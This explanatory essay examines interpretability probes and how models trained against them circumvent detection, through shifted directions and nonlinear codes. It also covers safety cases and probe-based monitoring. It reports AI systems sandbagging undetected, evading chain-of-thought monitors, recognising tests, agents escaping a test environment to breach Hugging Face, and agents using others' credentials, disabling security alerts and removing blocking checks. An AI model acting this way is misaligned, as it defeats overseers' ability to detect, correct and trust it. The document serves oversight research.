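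A probe that reads the second number would still detect gender perfectly, so it wouldn't reveal the problem either. Swapping the gender on a résumé would reveal it, because the score would still change by 3.

Models trained against a detector can learn to avoid it. Fel and colleagues call this "circumvention" rather than "obfuscation" because "obfuscation" suggests an intention to hide, whereas training only makes whatever changes reduce the loss.

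A low loss can also mean that the penalty has stopped applying to some word fragments. In the harmfulness experiments, the training code did not penalize fragments whose activations were more than twice as long as the original model's median. Training through the probe made activations longer, and in long runs it eventually pushed some past this limit.

### A procedure for checking

A tester should check the model's behaviour before looking inside it:

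1. *Test behaviour on new cases.* These should be matched pairs, or cases where the shortcut and the right answer disagree, and they should have played no part in training or in choosing the penalty's settings.
2. *Apply the original probe.* Run the same labelled inputs through the model before and after training. Because the inputs are identical, any change in the probe's accuracy comes from the activations.
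3. *Fit new readers* if the original probe has become less accurate, with separate examples for fitting and testing.
4. *Repeat the readings on a control model* that had the same training without the penalty, since ordinary training also changes activations.

The behaviour test shows whether enforcement worked, and the readings show whether people can still detect the concept inside the model. If the rule is about use, the concept should ideally stop affecting the output but remain easy to read. Such a rule allows the screener to encode gender, and a probe that still works lets someone monitor it.

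A working probe can't replace the behaviour test. In the longest runs that used a frozen copy of the model to reward harmless answers, the original probe still had an AUROC of about 0.85 and measured harmfulness was 0.01. But Mistral answered 40% of safe requests and Llama 58%.

### Five levels of monitoring

"We can still detect the concept" could mean that the original probe still works, or only that some new detector does. Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish five levels, each keeping less of the original probe than the one before.

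| Level | What the tester uses | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Original probe | The probe from before training | Everything |
| 2. Refitted linear probe | A new linear probe at the same layer | Type of probe, layer and model |
| 3. Nonlinear probe | A new, more flexible probe at the same layer | Layer and model |
| 4. Another layer | A new probe elsewhere in the network | Model |
| 5. Another model | A separate model that reads the input or output | Nothing |

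If a probe works only after refitting, any monitor already in use has failed, and replacing it requires labelled examples. Success with another model is not evidence of what the trained model encodes. Nonlinear probes also need control labels.

### Where the concept can go

When the original probe fails, the readings from new probes help show why.

| What happened to the concept | Original probe | Refitted linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
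|---|---|---|---|
| Its encoding barely changed | Works | Works | Works |
| It moved to a new direction | Fails | Works | Works |
| It survives in a nonlinear code | Fails | Fails | Works |
| It disappeared from the layer | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Fel and colleagues found all of these outcomes on the version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always match. When they penalised a fixed background direction while training all of DINOv2, the background's difference of means moved away from that direction, so they recomputed it during training.

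With the gradient × input penalty at the last layer, the background disappeared from the activations instead. In each class, the average activations for birds on land and on water merged, and even a new nonlinear probe could not detect the background. This penalty also falls when the network encodes the concept more weakly. When the researchers stopped the penalty from encouraging weaker encoding, the background stayed readable.

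A nonlinear probe may fail to find the background because the probe is too weak. This is less of a concern at the last layer, where the probe was more flexible than the classifier, so if the probe could not find the background, the classifier probably could not use it. At a middle layer, the later layers may be able to extract more than the probe can, so the tester has to rely on the model's behaviour and on probes at later layers.

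### Why the concept moves

Fel and colleagues explain the move to a new direction with a small linear model. Suppose a layer produces *z*₁ = *k* and *z*₂ = *c*, where *k* is the intended concept and *c* the unwanted one. The two concepts are independent, and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The target is *k* + *c*, and the network outputs *z*₁ + *z*₂, so its error is zero. An engineer then deletes *z*₂ and continues training.

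The output is now *k*, so the error (output minus target) is −*c*. The network can reduce this error by adding some of *c* to *z*₁. If it adds *uc*, the output is *k* + *uc*, and the average loss is ½(*u* − 1)². The slope of this loss at *u* = 0 is −1, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the first training step raises *u* to 0.1, and *u* keeps growing towards 1.

Training doesn't adjust the part of the network that writes *c* into *z*₂, because *z*₂ no longer affects the output. *z*₁ ends up as *k* + *c*, and the network uses the unwanted concept as much as before. A probe on the deleted number has an AUROC of 0.5, while a new linear probe on *z*₁ reaches 0.875.

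The general formula for a linear model is:

change in how the layer encodes *c* = −(*Pw*) × average(error × *c*)

Here *w* holds the weights the final layer applies to the activation, and *P* deletes the unwanted direction, so *Pw* is what remains of the direction the final layer reads. This remaining direction is needed to read the intended concept, so the new encoding grows along it too. In the example, deleting *z*₁ as well would remove *c* but also *k*.

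If the error is unrelated to the unwanted concept, the average in the formula is zero and nothing pushes the concept back into the model. This can happen when the intended concept predicts the training labels perfectly by itself. The push is strongest when the unwanted concept adds information that the model can't get elsewhere, as the surgeons' ink may have done.

Stopping training early can help if other features predict most of the concept. In one version of the linear model, the intended features explained about 90% of the concept's variation. At the stopping point the researchers calculated, training had reversed about 98% of the increase in loss, but the model relied on the concept only 53% as much as before. When the concept was unrelated to the intended features, the same recovery in loss brought reliance back to 86%. Both versions return to full reliance if trained for long enough.

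### A code that linear probes cannot read

A concept can also remain encoded in the relation between two numbers. Suppose *c* and *k* are again independent and each is 1 or −1, but the layer stores *k* and the product *h* = *ck*.

| *c* | *k* | *h* = *ck* | *hk* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Whatever the value of *c*, *h* is 1 half the time and −1 half the time, so *h* alone gives no information about *c*. Even a linear probe that reads both *h* and *k* has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance, for any choice of weights. But multiplying *h* by *k* recovers the concept exactly, because *hk* = *ck*² = *c*.

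The next layer can do this with two ReLUs, a common type of unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For these values, *c* = ReLU(*h* + *k*) + ReLU(−*h* − *k*) − 1.

Linear erasure can leave such a code in place. LEACE makes the average activation the same with and without the concept, but in the table these averages are already equal. The concept is encoded in the relation between *h* and *k*, which always match when *c* is 1 and have opposite signs when *c* is −1.

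Fel and colleagues found evidence of this kind of code when they applied LEACE at a middle layer of DINOv2 while training the whole model. At that layer, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.44 for the background and a refitted linear probe had 0.59, both close to chance, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Someone who used only linear probes there would have concluded that the background was gone. Two layers later, both linear probes worked again, which suggests that the later layers had made the code linear again. These results show that the information survived in how activations vary together, but they don't establish that it was stored as an exact product.

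Repeated erasure can strengthen the code. In a small artificial network, the researchers recomputed and erased the concept's direction at different intervals.

| | Every 20 steps or more | Every 10 steps or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| How well a linear probe predicts the concept (*R*²) | 0.90 to 0.93 | At most 0.014 |
| Task accuracy after one more erasure | About 0.50 | 0.80 |

The best possible accuracy was 0.652 without the concept and 0.806 with it. With slow updates, the network rebuilt a linear encoding of the concept between erasures, along directions it also needed for the intended features, so another erasure removed both and reduced its accuracy to chance. With frequent updates, the network kept using the concept through a nonlinear encoding that a nonlinear probe could decode almost perfectly (*R*² of 0.99).

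The code was useful only because a later layer could decode it. When the researchers removed the nonlinear layer above the erasure, the code was still there, but accuracy fell to 0.50.

This is a reason to be cautious about updating a direction very often, but it comes from one training run of a toy network. It also involves erasure, which removes the concept from what later layers receive, whereas a penalty on the concept's influence can leave it there. In DINOv2, the original probe still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 after influence penalties at the same middle layer, even though the researchers updated the direction every 100 steps.

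### Readings from language models

In the language models, the original probe degraded most when the training algorithm sent gradients through the probe's score into the activations. The table shows Fel and colleagues' measurements after training. The number puzzle results are balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on forbidden and permitted actions), and the rest are AUROCs. Chance is 0.5 for both.

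| Training | Original probe before | Original probe after | Refitted linear probe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle, gradients through the probe's score | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Number puzzle, other variants | 0.98 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Harmfulness, gradients through the probe's score | 0.87 | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Harmfulness, same probe used only as a reward | 0.87 | 0.84 to 0.86 | — |
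| Sycophancy, influence penalty | 0.981 | 0.931 | 1.00 |

All the probe-based methods nearly eliminated cheating on the number puzzle, so checking behaviour alone would have missed the damage to the original probe. The researchers took these readings by running the same texts through each later version of the model. The texts were the original model's own attempts for the number puzzle, answers from an existing dataset for harmfulness, and short replies written from templates for sycophancy. Using fixed texts isolates changes in the activations, but it doesn't show how well the probe works on text the trained model writes.

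Another comparison supports the conclusion about gradients. The researchers started with a method that scored harmfulness in a frozen copy of the model, then added a penalty whose gradients passed through the original probe into the trained model's activations. This lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. They ran each harmfulness setting only once, but the effect was in the same direction in both models and in the number puzzle.

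Longer training made the damage worse. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, about the same gain as in a control model trained without the harmfulness penalty. The model therefore still encoded harmfulness linearly, but in a different direction.

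Using an old probe from another layer would not have solved the problem. The penalty acted at layer 19, but old probes became less accurate from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradients also passed through the earlier layers.

Measuring how far the concept direction has turned is also a poor substitute for testing the probe. On Mistral, the difference of means for harmfulness turned by up to 62 degrees when gradients passed through the probe. It also turned by about 50 degrees with rewards from the frozen model, yet the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. The probe could still work because its direction is not the same as the difference of means.

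The perfect score for sycophancy may overstate how well the probe detects it. The test compared replies that gave in to the user with replies that held firm, and each came from one of five short templates, such as "I stand corrected" for giving in. The researchers hid the final answer from the probe and used different questions for fitting and testing. But a probe could still do well by recognising the wording of an apology, which is easier than detecting sycophancy in ordinary conversation.

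### The dispute over training on internal signals

Some critics think developers shouldn't train on internal signals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unwanted thoughts partly reduces those thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, called training an AI with interpretability techniques "The Most Forbidden Technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes both and agrees that the practice deserves its bad reputation, but defends it under some conditions.

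The critics argue that developers need to detect misbehaviour with a test the model hasn't been trained to pass. If developers use a probe to train the model, a good score on that probe becomes weak evidence that the model is safe. They might then gain a modest improvement in behaviour but lose their best means of oversight.

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to predict what a model would learn from each piece of data, and intervene in training to change it. Thomas McGrath, a senior author with Fel and colleagues, is among those who favour studying this approach. They accept that circumvention happens but argue that each form they found leaves a trace that a suitable detector can find. They also point out that ordinary training can undermine monitoring, for instance when developers adjust rewards in response to cheating they observe.

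Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also wants more research. He thinks all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and only experiments can show whether internal measures are riskier than external ones. He has not concluded that developers should use internal measures to train the most capable models. He is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe, and the results from the small network give some support to that worry.

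Both sides want to keep some detectors out of training, but they disagree mainly about whether those detectors will still work afterwards. The refitted probes support Goodfire's side, since they recovered the concept in all the language-model experiments. The old probes at other layers support the critics. They failed even though the penalty never used them, so keeping a detector out of training is not enough to make it independent.

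Refitting a probe also requires labelled examples. In these experiments, the researchers knew which actions were forbidden and which answers were harmful. If a model had developed a kind of deception that nobody had noticed, developers would have no examples of it to fit a new probe to, and might have only the original probe.

The evidence favours continued research over a ban or routine use. A developer who does train on an internal signal should avoid backpropagating through the probe's score where possible, and should reserve several detectors, fitted to different data and layers, for checking the model afterwards. The developer should not use these detectors to choose which version of the model to release, because repeatedly picking the version that scores best on a detector also optimises against it.

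### What remains untested at frontier scale

Fel and colleagues leave open whether their mostly favourable readings would hold for frontier models. The language-model readings above come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training runs were also short, with 50 updates for most of the harmfulness readings and 150 for the number puzzle. In the small network, nonlinear codes developed more slowly than new linear directions, so a short run could end before a nonlinear code appeared.

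A larger model might also encode a concept in ways these probes would miss. It could combine the concept with several others instead of one, or spread it across layers or the words of a text. The researchers consider such encodings possible and do not claim that their five levels would detect them all.

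## Using concept checks in the oversight of AI systems

Concept checks can help the people who oversee an AI system with four kinds of decision:

- *Whether to release a model.* A check can reveal that the model depends on something it should ignore, even though it passes ordinary tests.
- *When to flag a running model.* A probe can read a concept from the activations as the model works and alert someone when the score is high.
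- *How to correct a single decision.* A reviewer can change one concept, rerun the model and see whether that concept affected the outcome.
- *What to investigate after an incident.* Investigators can repeat the case with one suspected cause changed at a time.

### Where the check fits in a safety case

Release decisions in safety-critical industries often rest on a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Schwalbe and Schels drew a template for neural networks, in which each claim rests on the claims below it. Simplified, it looks like this:

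- The system is acceptably safe to operate.
  - Its developers followed the relevant standard.
  - Safeguards prevent, detect or limit the effects of remaining faults.
  - Systematic faults in the network, which recur under the same conditions, are unlikely.
    - The network performs safely on a representative test set.
    - **The network uses the correct concepts and relations.**
      - It uses the essential concepts.
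      - It applies sensible reasoning to them.
    - The network is robust to small changes in its input.

Testing, concept checks and robustness checks complement each other because each covers a different kind of failure. A pedestrian detector might correctly use heads and legs but miss people at night because its training images were all taken in daylight. Only testing at night would reveal this. Another detector might recognise pedestrians by the pavement under them. It could pass the tests and robustness checks, then miss someone walking on a motorway.

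### Filling in one branch for a pedestrian detector

The table fills in the branch on concepts and relations, using the tests from earlier sections.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The network encodes heads and legs | A probe for each, tested on new images and compared with control labels | The probe does no better than on the control labels |
| It uses them | Pairs of images that differ only in whether the head or legs are visible | The detection score stays the same |
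| It ignores clothing colour | The same person in the same scene with a different coat | Changing the coat changes whether the network detects the person |
| It follows known rules, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian" | A solver's search for violations, or a count of violations on street scenes | Many visible heads with no pedestrian detected |
| The rules it has learned are sensible | A simpler model that imitates the detector from concept scores, for an expert to inspect | A rule such as "pavement implies pedestrian" |

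Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, developed methods for several of these rows and tried them on full-sized object detectors. The methods check whether a network represents eyes or other facial features, and whether its representations stay the same when body size changes. Both checks show only what the network encodes, so testers still need the paired images to show that it uses those concepts. The original template has the same weakness, since it lists concept analysis as evidence that the network "uses essential concepts".

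Schwalbe also turned rules into a monitor for a running network. The monitor uses small concept readers attached to the network to score how well each output fits a rule such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". It found a substantial number of errors, which also supports the separate claim that safeguards detect remaining faults.

The amount of evidence matters as well as the kind. If changing a pedestrian's coat makes no difference in 3,000 independently chosen pairs of scenes, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.1% for similar scenes. But a fleet of cars that passes a million pedestrians a day could still have up to 1,000 such failures daily. The safety case therefore also needs safeguards outside the network, such as a second sensor.

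### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI now wants to apply this kind of argument before a model is finished. On 28 September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes a safety case as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

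Concept checks are harder to use as evidence about a model in training than about a pedestrian detector, which has one task and fixed weights. A model in training keeps changing, so a probe that worked last week may no longer work, and developers would have to repeat the checks throughout the run.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. Under one guideline, developers would track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. Concept checks suit this tracking well because a model can use the concept "this is a test" without mentioning it.

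### When a model recognises a test

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. They can make its behaviour look better or worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they are being assessed. Surprisingly, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

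A developer can measure the effect of the concept "this is a test" by estimating a direction for it from matched pairs of artificial and real tasks, then removing that direction. Removing random directions again serves as the control.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests normally, 10% with the concept removed and 3% with random directions removed. About seven percentage points of the increase are then specific to the concept's direction, and the original 2% was probably too reassuring. Anthropic reported a test of this kind in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where some kinds of misbehaviour became more common when Anthropic suppressed the concept.

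This result needs the same caution as any other result from removing a direction. The direction might partly represent "this request is suspicious". If so, removing it would also make the model less careful with real requests.

### As written reasoning becomes less dependable

Many developers monitor language models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. This is easier than interpreting activations, but it works only if the text contains the information developers need.

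OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which describes the decline as "substantial".

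OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November found more signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. In some tests, it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. Monitors could still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts when they had access to both the model's reasoning and its actions.

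A model's architecture may make the problem worse. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times, so the model can do more of its work without producing text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

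Concept checks become more valuable in this situation because they read or change activations directly. But they may not be reliable on such models. In a looped network, the same layer produces a new activation on each pass, so a probe fitted to one pass might fail on the next.

### Probes as live safeguards

OpenAI uses activation probes to watch models as they run. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system introduced after a July incident in which the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Probes check the activations at every word fragment a model produces, then pass possible problems to automated reviewers that use more compute. If staff cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of the highest-priority alert, they are expected to pause the activity. The whole monitoring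 system adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) lists the probes as the first of four layers for detecting misalignment. A language model reviews what the probes flag, an agent investigates further, and an automated investigation comes last. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible and accepted false alarms as a result. OpenAI also sends the language model a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* says the company is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment.

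OpenAI sends frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, straight to the reviewer without screening them with probes first. In August, it had described frontier training runs as among its highest-risk workloads. So its probes mainly reduce the cost of monitoring, and it doesn't rely on them where a miss could do the most damage.

When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the current system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that this is the company's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation. The replay also tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

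Probes may be especially useful for detecting reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour and that probes can detect it in real time. Such a signal can be enough for an alarm even if the model doesn't use it to decide whether to cheat. Given Goodfire's commercial interest, independent replication would be valuable.

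### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

A probe can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the cases it flags. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and 100 of them involve sabotage. Its probe catches 95% of the sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. A second reviewer then keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

| | Sabotage | Harmless | Share that is sabotage |
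|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the probe | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the reviewer | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |

More than 99% of the probe's flags are false alarms, even though it is more accurate than most of the probes in earlier sections. Automatically stopping every flagged session would interrupt about 10,000 harmless sessions each day. With the second reviewer, people have fewer than 200 cases to examine, and almost half of those are real.

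This improvement depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If both flag harmless security research that mentions sabotage, the reviewer will keep many more false alarms. If the reviewer relies on written reasoning that leaves out the sabotage, it may dismiss cases the probe correctly flagged.

The probe also misses five cases of sabotage a day. Checking a random 5% of unflagged sessions would require reviewing almost 50,000 extra sessions a day, and the sample would include one of the missed cases about every four days. Such a sample is therefore better for estimating how much the probe misses than for stopping individual cases.

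### Correcting decisions and investigating incidents

When a rejected applicant appeals, a reviewer can change the gender on the résumé and run the screening model again. If the model now accepts the applicant, the reviewer has good reason to overturn the rejection and to check other applicants for the same fault. If the model still rejects the applicant, gender probably did not decide this case, but another concept may have. In a concept bottleneck model, the reviewer can also correct a wrong concept score and have the model recalculate its decision.

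Incident investigators can use the same approach. OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The company thinks the agent also applied the instruction to monitoring notifications. To test this, an investigator could restart the agent from the same point with the original instruction, without it, and with a version that forbids only messages to colleagues. If the agent disables the alerts only under the original wording, the explanation is probably right.

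When an agent has disabled security alerts, a probe could help distinguish two causes. If the agent's activations did not encode that these were security alerts, it probably failed to recognise what it was turning off. If they did, the information was available and the agent disabled the alerts anyway, so better recognition would not fix the problem. This requires a probe that works on the version of the model involved.

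Investigators need good records for such tests. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tamper-proof storage of agent transcripts, and OpenAI already restarts agents from recorded contexts, using another language model to simulate their tools' responses. It warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal to the agent that the situation is artificial, which may change its behaviour. Investigators should therefore first rerun the unedited case and check that the agent still takes the original action.

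### From the right concepts to control

A system is controllable if people can change or stop what it does and get the result they intended. Evidence that the system uses the right concepts is not enough to establish this, for several reasons.

**A model can use the right concepts for the wrong goal.** A screener that uses only years of experience, *a*, and computes a score of −2*a* would rank the least experienced applicants first. A "must use" rule catches this if it specifies whether the score should rise or fall with experience. Agents are harder to check, because an agent needs the concept of a security boundary both to respect one and to find a way around it. Developers can test how this concept affects an agent's actions by giving the agent matched tasks with and without a boundary. OpenAI also uses auditor agents that modify tasks in search of misbehaviour. These auditors have found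 models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked the models' progress. Such tests cover only the situations that people or auditor agents construct.

**The list of concepts may be incomplete.** A safety case can account for this by claiming only that the network meets its requirements on the listed concepts, and leaving the rest to testing and monitoring. Developers can add a concept to the list each time they discover a new failure. This improves the list, but it does not limit how much harm a concept nobody has thought of could cause.

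**Detectors produce too many false alarms to trigger action without review.** Several layers of review can make the alarms manageable, as in the sabotage example. But review takes time, and an agent may do harm before anyone responds.

**Outsiders often cannot see a model's activations.** They can edit inputs, but the other checks need access to the activations. Companies can give selected outsiders that access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire and three organisations that evaluate AI models (Apollo Research, METR and Transluce). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and details of monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it finds.

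This access is an improvement, but it is limited. thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a removal affects its conclusions, but readers still could not check the missing evidence themselves.
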